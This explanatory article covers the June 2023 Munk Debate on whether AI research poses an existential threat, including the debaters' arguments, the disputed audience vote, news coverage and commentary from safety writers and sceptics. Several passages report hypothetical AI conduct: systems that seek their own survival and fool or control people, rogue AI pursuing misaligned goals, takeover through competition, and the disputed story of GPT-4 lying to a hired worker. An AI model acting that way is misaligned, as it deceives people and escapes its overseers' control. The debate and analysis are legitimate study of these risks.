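# Reception and aftermath of the June 2023 Munk Debate on AI as an existential threat

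## The argument over AI and extinction in early 2023, and the debate of 22 June

On 22 June 2023, at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, four scientists debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it (the Pro side), Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it (the Con side), and Rudyard Griffiths moderated. The Con side won because the vote shifted three percentage points toward it, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), though most of the audience still backed the resolution.

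The swing is the net change in the audience's vote between the start and the end. Griffiths, who chairs the Munk Debates, defined "existential threat" when he interviewed the debaters for The Hub, a Canadian publication of which he was executive director. He meant a danger that would either end human civilisation or set it back so badly that it could never return to its earlier course. He told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately set a high bar, though a threat could meet it without ending civilisation.

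### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The argument had been building since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Both are autoregressive language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Bengio told Griffiths that the recent advances had changed his mind about the danger of superhuman AI (AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks), and that they "were not even scientific advances". They had come from more computing power and more data. If money alone could buy that much progress, there was less reason to expect further progress to wait for a new discovery.

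At the end of March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit of which Tegmark was president, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed too.

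People often described the letter as asking for more than it did. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to ban AI research and development in general, or systems already on the market. Yet Griffiths introduced Tegmark's interview by saying that Tegmark had led a call for a moratorium on "AI research and development", the phrase used in the resolution. That made it easy to confuse the question of whether a danger exists with the question of whether to stop work.

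In May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and LeCun, resigned from Google so that he could speak openly about the risks of AI. LeCun, who had worked with him in Toronto in the late 1980s, told Griffiths that Hinton had once thought human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away. Hinton now thought it was perhaps 20, so he had begun to think about consequences that had not worried him before. LeCun disagreed with Hinton's conclusion because he did not believe that an intelligent system must want to dominate.

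At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, then published the extinction statement, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Hinton signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Tegmark told Griffiths that he found this extremely encouraging. The statement didn't commit anyone to stopping anything, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign.

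Open dissent from inside the field came within days. Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to the readers of his newsletter, wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Andrew Ng is a computer scientist known for teaching machine learning to large audiences online, and he said that he respected Bengio and Hinton. The risks he recognised were bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power. He also collected the objections of others, and they differ a good deal in weight:

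- The linguist Emily Bender called talk of AI doom a distraction from harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. This is a point about attention, and it could hold even if the risk of extinction were real.
- Chris Manning, who works on language and AI, held that a large, quiet majority of the field did not share the fear. That is a head count, and it leaves open who is right.
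- The investor Marc Andreessen argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic. Ng thought this sound, but granted that the current wave had "buy-in from prominent scientists", which the older panics he listed had mostly lacked.

Ng ended by promising to talk to people who did see a risk of extinction, and to report back.

LeCun was blunter, calling the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris on 13 June, Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* for *Fortune*. He conceded that machines would eventually outsmart people, but not for many years. He said they would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that nobody would build them if they proved unsafe. He opposed any rule that put research "under lock and key". Taylor set his remarks beside a survey of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit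 that week, of whom 42 per cent said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years and 58 per cent said it never could. Business leaders are no authority on the question, but the figures give some idea of how widely the worry had spread by the week before the debate.

### An earlier round, in 2021

Griffiths had put nearly the same question to Mitchell in February 2021, when she debated Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on the Munk Debates podcast. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the resolution was that the pursuit of "true AI" ranks among "the great existential risks of our time". Russell spoke in favour.

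His argument, as summarized by the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body on whose council Mitchell sat, drew on the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would become gold and so lost his food and family to the wish. He argued that a machine with one fixed objective, such as getting people to click on a web page, likewise ignores anything the objective leaves out. Mitchell replied that seven decades of research had shown AI to be much harder than people thought, and that superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term risk. She wanted attention on surveillance, racial and gender bias, and untrustworthy systems already in use.

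Mitchell also argued that a machine that misread incomplete instructions, as in the Midas story, would not be truly intelligent, according to a commentary from the same year, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. This does not quite answer Russell's worry about what a machine pursues, because a machine could understand its makers perfectly well and still pursue something else. Mitchell made the same argument in Toronto two years later.

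### The debaters and the format

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies systems like GPT-4. Tegmark first became known as a cosmologist and by 2023 was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working on machine learning. LeCun worked at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, studied abstraction and analogy-making in AI systems and had written a popular book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

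Each debater gave a six-minute opening statement and then a brief rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) describes this order ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Its writer sided with Bengio and Tegmark but thought the debate was well structured and fair. The audience voted before the opening statements and again after the closing ones. The side that gains support between the two votes wins, so a side can win a Munk Debate while most of the audience still disagrees with it.

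### The four cases in the interviews

Griffiths recorded his interviews with the debaters shortly before the debate, but Munk Debates did not release them, as *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), until 4 July, so the sold-out audience voted without having heard them. They are still the best record of what each debater meant to argue, because each had time to complete their arguments.

Tegmark named three routes to extinction. The first was rogue AI, a system that relentlessly pursues a goal not aligned with human goals. He compared this to people wiping out species by felling rainforest for money, without any ill will towards the animals. The second was malicious use. Even if engineers made an AI that always obeyed its owner, some owners, like the people who carry out mass shootings, would want to kill as many others as possible.

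In the remaining route, people lose control to AI through competition, even if no machine disobeys and no owner intends to kill anyone. Companies with human chief executives, armies with human generals and countries with human governments lose out to rivals that put AI in those roles. Each replacement is a sensible response to competition, but eventually people are neither in control nor economically useful. Tegmark thought it "pretty obvious that that could end badly", and called this the most obvious danger and the least discussed. He wanted AI regulated like medicines, so that a company would have to persuade a public agency that its product was safe before selling it. He considered this urgent because, he said, many people expected superhuman AI within two years or even one.

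Bengio put more weight on the danger from people than from machines. He argued that once AI smarter than humans is powerful and easy to obtain, it is "almost certain" that somebody malicious or misguided will give it instructions that lead to a catastrophe. When Griffiths asked why a machine would want to harm anyone, Bengio answered with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. He said that survival is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, since a system that no longer exists achieves nothing. A system that aims to survive has a reason to control its surroundings, including people, whom it might need to please or fool. He added that the goals engineers write down never quite match what they want, and that a capable system can amplify the mismatch.

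Bengio said he did not know how long it would take to build superhuman AI. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he said current systems lacked deliberate reasoning, which might take a few years or decades to add. He would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, given how little the world had done about climate change over a longer period. His position is easier to defend than Tegmark's because it holds even if the short forecasts turn out wrong. But he overreached when he listed LeCun among the experts who thought smarter-than-human AI could come in just a few years. LeCun had told reporters in Paris the week before that it was many years off.

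LeCun called the matter "just another engineering problem". He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe in 2023 to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented it. He thought that such AI would not emerge by surprise, because people would have to build it deliberately. They would start with systems much less intelligent than humans, which they could run in a closed environment and switch off, and gradually make them smarter. He also argued that AI would not have a drive to dominate. Evolution gave baboons and chimpanzees that drive because they live in hierarchies, he said, while orangutans are also clever but lack it. He said that bad actors were outnumbered and less well funded than the good people, who would also have more powerful AI. As an example, he pointed to social media companies, which already used AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

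Engineers learn from engines that break, so the turbojet comparison holds for AI only if people survive and notice the first bad failures. LeCun's answer to this was his gradual approach. But he also told Griffiths that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. He said his own safer design was not yet built, "so we don't know if it works". These statements seem at odds with his closing words on the subject: "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

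Mitchell started from the AI systems of 2023, which she said were tools that people use, with no agency or desires. She thought press reports misled the public about this, citing a story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software, and had lied to the worker about it. Mitchell had looked into the case and found that GPT-4 could not access the web, and that a person had guided it through prompts, suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in.

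Her second argument came from her own field, the study of complex systems. She said such systems are fragile but also resilient, and that the many layers of institutions and technology in a modern society protect it against any single shock. AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but she thought none of that came close to the standard Griffiths had set. The only scenario she found at all plausible was a bad actor using AI, and she doubted that AI would give such a person any new power to destroy humanity. Finally, she argued that talk of extinction is itself harmful because it distorts how people think about AI and puts its benefits at risk. She added that it was "great marketing" for the companies. In making this case, she described an existential risk as something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity", which omits the second half of the definition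 Griffiths had just read to her, the half that Tegmark's argument about competition relies on.

### On stage

The arguments on stage were shorter and sharper, judging by the Canadian Press report of that evening, iNFOnews' *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*. Tegmark said that the damage AI can do was "growing exponentially", and that a system able to do years of research in hours could work on deadlier bioweapons or on improving itself. Bengio focused on human weakness, saying that governments need to regulate because lots of people believe conspiracy theories and some people will act strangely and do great harm. He announced that he would turn his research towards safety.

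LeCun promised "a renaissance" and repeated that good people would have the more powerful AI. Mitchell argued, as she had against Russell, that it was a fallacy to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in all respects but had no common-sense understanding of them. She said nobody would give "unchecked autonomy and resources" to a machine that lacked this understanding.

LeCun and Mitchell both argued the Con side, but for different reasons. Von Wendt showed this in a table of all four debaters' positions as he understood them from the stage. He was partisan, and Bengio had him correct one entry, because the figure of 10 to 50 per cent was an estimate for superhuman AI, not existential risk, and came from a show of hands at a research workshop.

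| Question | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes, though important pieces are missing | No |
| Could malicious users cause an existential catastrophe with AI? | No, the good side will have better AI | No, AI adds little to threats that already exist |
| Could rogue AI cause one? | No, people will not build AI that is unsafe | No, AI will stay below human level for a long time |
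| Will superhuman AI seek power? | No, its makers will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |

Other viewers noticed the same split. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* (2023) that LeCun saw no existential risk because people will solve the problem, while Mitchell rejected any such risk in the foreseeable future. A later post, *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), quotes Mitchell on stage dismissing "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI", and adds that this did not seem to be LeCun's view. A listener who came to expect superhuman AI soon would have had to give up most of Mitchell's case but not LeCun's, while one who doubted that LeCun's unbuilt design would work could still have agreed with Mitchell that there was no hurry.

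## The audience vote, the news reports and the rest of 2023

The audience could only vote for or against the resolution, so the result cannot show whether LeCun or Mitchell won people over. The count itself may also be unreliable, because the electronic voting failed at the end of the evening.

### The count

Before the opening statements, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the resolution and 33 per cent against it. When the organisers asked whether the debate might change their minds, 92 per cent said yes. Griffiths called this extraordinary and possibly a record for the series, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, which has the fullest account of the vote.

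After the closing statements the voting page would not load, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. Von Wendt gathered from Griffiths's remarks that he could not see a clear majority. Von Wendt counted the hands of the people sitting behind the stage, who are visible in the video, and got almost a tie. A result of 61 to 39 also appeared on the screen. Munk Debates then asked the audience to vote by email and later posted a final tally.

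| Stage | Method | Pro | Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | Electronic vote | 67% | 33% |
| End of the evening | Figure on screen, after the voting failed | 61% | 39% |
| After the event | Votes by email | 64% | 36% |

The official result, recorded on the Munk Debates results page, is a Con win with a swing of three points. *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a post on the technology blog Global Nerdy the following week, instead reported a Con gain of 4 per cent. So did a reader who copied the final tally into the comments under von Wendt's post and attributed the extra point to rounding. Rounding could explain it if, for example, the Pro vote fell from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent. Those figures round to 67 and 64, which are three points apart, but the drop of 3.8 points rounds to four.

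The 61 to 39 on the screen is harder to explain. Munk Debates had shown an audience a wrong result before, in November 2018, when Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, debated the writer David Frum on populism. According to the correction in Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate* (2018), the organisers had announced the answers to the question about changing one's mind instead of the closing vote. The closing vote was 28 to 72, the same as the opening vote, so the debate was a draw. Griffiths told HuffPost Canada (2018) that the organisers were using real-time electronic voting instead of paper ballots for the first time, and he blamed "behind-the-scenes confusion".

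The same mix-up cannot explain the 2023 figure, because the answers to that question were 92 to 8. Perhaps the screen showed only the votes that got through before the system failed. If so, we can learn little from it, since nobody knows how many people cast them.

### What a swing of three points can show

The swing is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. If 10 per cent of the audience had moved to Con and 7 per cent to Pro, the swing would be three points even though 17 per cent had changed sides. In principle, anything from 3 to 69 per cent of the audience could have changed sides and produced the same totals. The upper limit is implausible, since it would require everyone on the Con side to switch to Pro and 36 per cent of the audience to switch from Pro to Con.

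So Munk Debates (2023) was wrong to report, in a summary posted on 28 June, that "only 3 percent of the Munk Debate audience changed their opinions". The reader who copied out the final tally similarly concluded that most of the 92 per cent who said they could change their minds had not done so. That may well be true, but the swing does not show it.

All of this assumes that the same people voted both times, which is unlikely. The number of email votes is unknown. If, for example, 500 people had replied and were a random sample of the hall, the 95 per cent margin of error on the final 64 per cent would be about four points either way, more than the whole swing.

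People who answer an email are not a random sample, though, and a slight difference in reply rates between the two sides could affect the result as much as the debate did. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that nobody changed their mind but 40 per cent of Con supporters replied and 35 per cent of Pro supporters did. The tally would still be 64 to 36. The bias could also run the other way and hide a larger shift towards Con. People who voted by email also had time to discuss the debate first, so their votes measure something slightly different from a vote taken in the hall.

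The Soho Forum, a debate series in New York, avoids part of this problem. Its voting app counts only people who vote both before and after, so a change in turnout cannot create a swing. The forum's director, Gene Epstein, writes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that he still regards any win by less than five points as a tie, partly because people can cheat by voting against their real opinion the first time and for it the second. He counted 14 results that close in 60 debates.

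The AI debate was also a dead heat by Epstein's rule, and its count was less reliable than his. The Soho Forum also lets people vote "undecided". The Munk percentages add up to 100 without an undecided share, so they don't distinguish people firmly on one side from those barely leaning towards it.

Small swings are common at the Munk Debates. Of the 26 earlier debates with an audience vote, 11 had a swing of three points or less, though the two in 2022 had swings of 16 and 19 points. Forum writers offered explanations for the June 2023 swing, including Mitchell's manner and the lopsided starting vote, but the swing may not have reflected a real change in opinion.

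The evidence for a Pro majority is stronger than the evidence for the swing. If the hall was evenly split at the end, Pro supporters would have had to answer the email at about 1.8 times the rate of Con supporters. That is possible, and the near-tie that von Wendt counted behind the stage suggests it, but it would require a much stronger response bias than the one needed to produce the swing.

The majority came from an audience that had bought tickets to a debate about AI, held three weeks after the extinction statement, and von Wendt accepted that this audience did not represent the general public. Some voters may also have meant something milder by "existential threat" than Griffiths did, since the interviews in which he defined the term were not yet public.

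### The news reports

There seems to have been little independent news coverage. The Canadian Press, a national news agency, published a report the same evening, which iNFOnews carried. It led with Bengio's announcement that he would redirect his research and quoted all four debaters. There was no final tally to report that night, but the report also left out the opening vote, in which most of the audience had taken Bengio's side.

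The Canadian news agency ended its report with regulation instead, although the debate's resolution concerned only whether a danger exists. It mentioned the pause letter, whose signatories included engineers from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and described the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the Canadian government was trying to pass. From 2025 at the earliest, the act would have banned "reckless and malicious" uses of AI, set up oversight by a commissioner and the industry minister, and imposed financial penalties. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

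The Hub gave the result a different emphasis. It began its headline with "AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd" and then acknowledged that a few people had come round to the other view. The organisers' results page names the Con side as the winner. Both are fair descriptions of the same vote, but they would give readers quite different ideas of how the evening had gone.

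However, Griffiths ran both The Hub and the Munk Debates, so The Hub's report is not evidence of outside interest in the event. The Munk School's *Rudyard Griffiths*, a biography on a University of Toronto website, lists both roles, and he has since become The Hub's publisher, according to Munk Debates' *Championing civil and substantive*. This does not make the report inaccurate, and its headline did not favour the winning side.

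The same goes for the recap that Griffiths recorded the next day with Janice Gross Stein, the founding director of the Munk School of Global Affairs, for the organisers' weekly podcast. According to the episode description in Munk Debates' *Friday Focus* (2023), they discussed which arguments on each side had most affected the audience. Munk Debates had apparently not posted the final tally yet, so the two would have had to judge this from the mood in the hall.

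The second half of the episode, available only to donors, was about the private submarine that had just been lost on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing five people. According to the description, it covered what the accident reveals about innovation, risk-taking and regulation, which is close to what the four debaters had disagreed about the night before.

### The public argument to the end of 2023

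Governments were discussing the dangers of AI before the debate and continued to do so afterwards. A US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman in May, and Bengio testified to the Senate in July. On 7 June, two weeks before the debate, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. The summit took place at Bletchley Park at the start of November, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

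The order of events is no reason to credit the debate with any of this. The pause letter and the extinction statement are more plausible influences because they came earlier and many prominent people had signed them. Politicians had little reason to cite the debate vote, which came from a concert hall audience in Toronto, shifted by three points and had problems with the count.

By the autumn, commentators were sorting the people in the argument into camps. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described three in *AI Risks* (2023), a *New York Times* essay that Schneier republished on his website on 9 October. They put Bengio and Hinton among the "doomsayers", who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. The "reformers" worry about harm that AI already does, such as racist policing and hiring systems that mark down women's résumés. The "warriors" talk about terrorists,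 criminals and a race with China, some out of concern for national security and some for profit.

Schneier and Sanders mostly sided with the reformers. They thought talk of apocalypse distracted from more immediate problems, as Mitchell had argued on stage. They also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who holds that existential dangers from AI would not be sudden and that people would have time to change course. LeCun's gradual approach depends on the same assumption.

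Much of the essay is about motives. Schneier and Sanders regarded the dispute as "a contest about control and power", and they argued that OpenAI and Meta were asking for rules that would be expensive to follow and would therefore protect them from smaller competitors. They proposed stricter use of the rules that already limit corporate power, more openness about how companies develop AI, and a publicly run AI project to compete with the private ones. A company's motives are relevant when it lobbies for a law, but they don't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning.

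The essay also treats extinction as a worry about the far future, although both Tegmark and Bengio had said in June that superhuman AI could be only a few years away. One of the first readers to comment on Schneier's website objected that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years, so one could consider the risk urgent without any special concern for distant generations.

The Con side does not fit the three camps well either. Mitchell shared the reformers' concern with bias and misinformation, but she thought superhuman AI was a long way off, which a reformer need not believe. LeCun expected superhuman AI but not a catastrophe, so he does not clearly belong to any camp. He also opposed restrictions on research, while Schneier and Sanders counted Mark Zuckerberg, who ran the company LeCun worked for, among those calling for regulation.

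The essay does not mention the debate, but Schneier knew the series. He had been a guest on its podcast on 13 June, nine days before the debate. According to *News Tagged "Munk Debates"* (2023), a page on his website, he argued in the episode that people were exaggerating the dangers of AI and that chatbots could strengthen democracy and restore trust in government.

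## How AI safety writers and sceptics judged the debate in June and July 2023

Karl von Wendt expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He skipped to the end of the recording and saw that the vote seemed to have moved against them. On 25 June he posted *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He admitted he was "heavily biased" and said he would have been among the 8 per cent of the audience who did not think the debate could change their minds.

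### Von Wendt's explanation and his readers

Von Wendt still thought the Pro side had much the stronger arguments. He thought it lost ground mainly because the Con side relied on familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology and that the media exaggerate, while the Pro side's arguments are harder for newcomers to follow. He also guessed, calling it highly speculative, that Mitchell's flat dismissals made LeCun look moderate, since LeCun admitted that superhuman AI was possible and attacked nobody.

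This explanation assumes that the audience's opinion shifted, which is uncertain because of problems with the vote. Both sides also used rules of thumb. As one reader pointed out, Tegmark also argued from past experience for the Pro side when he traced the growth of weapons from sticks to guns to bombs. Such arguments are weak evidence for either side, and an audience that hears both has to decide which precedent is more relevant.

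Von Wendt recommended that future debaters address the rules of thumb directly and start from two ideas in AI safety writing. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. The other is instrumental goals, such as the subgoal of survival that Bengio had described to Griffiths. He also suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, so that Bengio would seem moderate. This suggestion fits poorly with his advice to stay polite and his belief that Mitchell's manner had harmed her reputation. A reader who agreed with most of the post thought her manner had helped her, because audiences like confidence.

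Another reader, "as surprised by your summary as you were by the outcome", thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, including that AI will probably help with other existential risks, and accused Tegmark of attacking straw men and appealing to authority. Yet the debate moved this reader towards Bengio, because the Con side had offered only arguments the reader already knew and accepted. If many people in the hall reacted the same way, a side could argue better and still lose votes.

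Von Wendt replied that AI's help with other dangers is irrelevant to whether AI is itself dangerous. He was right as far as the resolution goes, but that help would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to do, because a technology that prevents more catastrophes than it causes could be worth the risk.

A more damaging comment under the post accepted the orthogonality thesis but called it weak evidence. The thesis establishes only that a very intelligent system with inhuman goals is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one. LeCun could accept it and still believe engineers will easily avoid such goals. However, it does rule out the claim, which von Wendt attributed to both LeCun and Mitchell, that intelligence alone makes a machine benevolent.

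Tegmark got the worst reviews of the four. A self-described sceptic about AI doom, commenting on a copy of the post on another forum, rated Bengio the best debater. The commenter rated Tegmark poor, partly because he kept asking his opponents for probabilities, and thought LeCun had done well but might have misled the audience by not saying that his plan for controllable AI was speculative.

When Bengio corrected von Wendt's table, he explained that the estimate of a 10 to 50 per cent chance of superhuman AI came from a show of hands among researchers in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. The chance of extinction would be that estimate multiplied by the chance that superhuman AI, once built, would kill everyone. If the second chance were one in five, for example, the chance of extinction would be 2 to 10 per cent.

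Bengio added that he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade but had only recently begun to write on the subject. Von Wendt had described the Pro case as resting on two decades of alignment research, which overstated at least Bengio's background in the field.

### Where the two sides talked past each other

Steven Byrnes also sided with Bengio and Tegmark, but his analysis of 27 June is more useful to an undecided reader, because he tried to work out what the debaters disagreed about. He listed five ways they had talked past each other.

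The mildest disagreement was about whether to count people's efforts to prevent a disaster when judging the risk. LeCun counted them, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would make the effort. Byrnes compared this to fires in cities. An outside observer can say that fires hardly ever spread through a city, but the fire chief has to think about it all the time. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, Bengio had made a similar point on stage when he told LeCun that proposing solutions "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

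In the comments, Byrnes put LeCun's view more sympathetically. Humanity would die out if everyone jumped off a cliff at once, but nobody calls that an existential threat, because ordinary behaviour already prevents it. LeCun seemed to think of AI in much the same way. But he had told Griffiths (2023) that making machines helpful would be "a difficult, arduous engineering project", whereas people avoid jumping off cliffs without any engineering.

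The debaters also spent a lot of time on timelines and the limits of language models, though the resolution mentions neither. Byrnes wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. A reader replied that several space agencies could calculate a meteor's path independently and that nobody can do this for AI. That is true, but it affects how sure we can be of the danger, while Byrnes was arguing only that a distant danger still counts. Byrnes was most annoyed with his own side, because Bengio came close to conceding that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years. Bengio had been clearer in his interview, saying that work should start now "whether it's three years or 30 years".

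Byrnes thought both sides also argued in ways meant to create a mood, which he considered useful for winning a debate but a bad way to find the truth. He gave no examples, but Mitchell's references to science fiction would qualify, as would Tegmark's remark to Griffiths that people who dismissed the risk reminded him of the film *Don't Look Up*, in which the public ignores an approaching comet.

All four debaters and Griffiths also kept drifting into policy. Byrnes wanted them to separate the question of whether a danger exists from the question of what governments should do about it, and his own views show that this is possible. He put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years at more than 10 per cent, yet he was weakly opposed to the proposed ban on large training runs. Finally, he objected to Mitchell's argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, an argument that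 critics outside the hall were also making at the time.

### Byrnes's cruxes with LeCun and Mitchell

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Byrnes's crux with LeCun was technical. In 2022 LeCun had published a design for a machine that plans its actions to keep a built-in "cost" low. Its makers would choose that cost so that the machine stayed obedient. Byrnes believed that a human-level AI built this way would instead pursue its own interests with callous disregard for people. He complained that LeCun treated the choice of a suitable cost as obvious and gave it only a sentence or two. Engineers would still face the alignment problem, because they would have to write down a cost that matches what they want.

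Much of LeCun's case depends on somebody knowing how to build a powerful AI that obeys. If nobody does, his promise that good people would have the more powerful AI is no help.

LeCun had admitted that he did not know whether his design would work, so his best reply is that people would abandon it if it failed. He told Griffiths that people in the 1950s had seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, including the US government-funded Project Orion, but had given them up as too dangerous. He said the same could happen to AI, though he did not expect it to.

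Project Orion is a less reassuring example than LeCun made it sound. It ended soon after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, so governments helped stop it, but LeCun opposed legal limits on AI research. States also kept building nuclear weapons, which are designed to be dangerous.

Byrnes disagreed with Mitchell about how much anyone can know about the future of AI. He thought nobody should be 99 per cent sure that dangerous AI is more than 30 years away. He noted that thirty years earlier, deep learning had been an obscure field and people boasted about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end, but pointed out that other researchers were working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and much else.

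Mitchell had not claimed 99 per cent certainty. She had told Griffiths that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, and her denials were about the near future. Her best argument was that people learn about the world through their bodies and by acting on it, and that much of what they learn is never written down. This is a good reason to doubt that a system trained only on text will understand the world as people do, but a weak reason to rule out everything else that researchers might try over 30 years.

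Byrnes also counted 30 years as part of the foreseeable future, since people plan for retirement, infrastructure and the climate over longer periods. Mitchell could answer that climate scientists project from tested physical models, while AI forecasters have nothing comparable. But without such models the date could be early or late, and her argument depends on it being late.

On stage, Mitchell had called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that outsmarts people but lacks common sense. Byrnes thought "common sense" covers two different things: knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and being moved by values, such as not murdering a friend to take his belongings. Capable sociopaths know what other people think is wrong, but that knowledge does not stop them. He expected AI to turn out the same way unless somebody found a new technique to prevent it.

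Mitchell might reply that people acquire understanding and values together by growing up among others, and that a machine would need something similar to understand us. That is a reasonable guess about machines, but sociopaths also grow up among others, and they can understand people without sharing their values.

The last disagreement was about evidence. Byrnes thought Mitchell wouldn't take the risk seriously without a mathematical model that had been checked against data. He asked readers to imagine astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships come closer every year. Nobody would have a validated model of what the aliens would do, he argued, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. Mitchell could answer that the astronomers can see the ships, whereas she had told Griffiths that she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in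 every part of life. Byrnes's example shows that we can take a danger seriously without a validated model, but not that AI is such a danger, which he accepted needs separate arguments.

### Sceptics who were not satisfied either

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, attended the debate. The next day, he wrote in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that he had arrived and left firmly on the Con side, though none of the four debaters had convinced him, because "they were all too superficial". He thought Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised and differed mainly in temperament. LeCun's message, which Gans summarised as trust in engineers, had made him "very nervous", though about nearer-term problems than superintelligence. Gans then offered three arguments he felt the Con side had missed, all of which assume that superintelligent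 machines will exist.

He began by asking why such a machine would bother to kill us. He argued that doing so would be difficult, that people would pose little threat to something so clever, and that space has far more resources than Earth. He added that a patient machine would leave the Earth intact because it wouldn't yet know what it might need from it.

But a machine could kill people without wanting them dead, as Tegmark's example of species lost with the rainforest shows. People could also threaten the machine without being clever, by building a rival to it. Gans allowed that the machine might use "some other control mechanisms" on us, probably without our noticing. Permanent control by a machine could well count as an existential threat under the second half of Griffiths's definition, which covers a civilisation that never returns to its earlier course.

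He next argued that a superintelligent machine would also face a control problem. If it built a more intelligent version of itself, that version might compete with it, so it would either stop improving itself or slow down until it had solved the problem. Gans had made this argument in a 2018 paper, and it counts against a sudden leap in intelligence. It is weaker if there are several machines, because one that waits may lose to one that keeps improving itself. Tegmark described the same pressure among companies and armies. A machine that did solve the problem would also have learned how to keep its successors working toward its own goals, which might not be ours.

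Finally, Gans asked where the alien superintelligences are. Civilisations that destroy themselves with nuclear weapons leave nothing for us to see, but machines that killed their makers would survive and spread, and they have had billions of years to reach us. Their absence is evidence about AI only if many civilisations got as far as building it. If intelligent life is extremely rare, we would expect to see no alien machines however dangerous AI is. There is also a selection effect, because if such machines had taken over the Earth long ago, nobody would be here to ask the question. Gans himself called all three arguments speculation.

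Tim Scarfe and David Foster, on the machine learning podcast MLST, complained mainly about speculation. According to the episode description, they thought Tegmark had given no credible account of how AI would lead to extinction and that LeCun had been too general to support his side. They agreed strongly with Mitchell and concluded that nobody had made an evidence-based case that today's AI is an existential threat.

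The Pro side did not need to make that case, because the resolution was about research and development. Bengio had also said in his interview that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself. Scarfe and Foster also objected to a claim they attributed to Bengio, that machines would necessarily want to preserve themselves. He had argued only that survival helps a system that already has a goal. In another comment on LessWrong, Bengio described an AI that only builds theories of how the world works, and said that agency and rewards make a system prefer some outcomes to others.

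They had a better point when they objected that nobody had explained how extinction would happen, and people who shared Tegmark's worries raised the same objection. One of Byrnes's readers wanted clear, step-by-step scenarios. Byrnes answered that in a short debate it is enough to argue that the possibility deserves consideration. Specific scenarios do invite people to pick at the details, but another reader asked what the alternative was, and thought that saying a clever AI would "find a way" would convince nobody.

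### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

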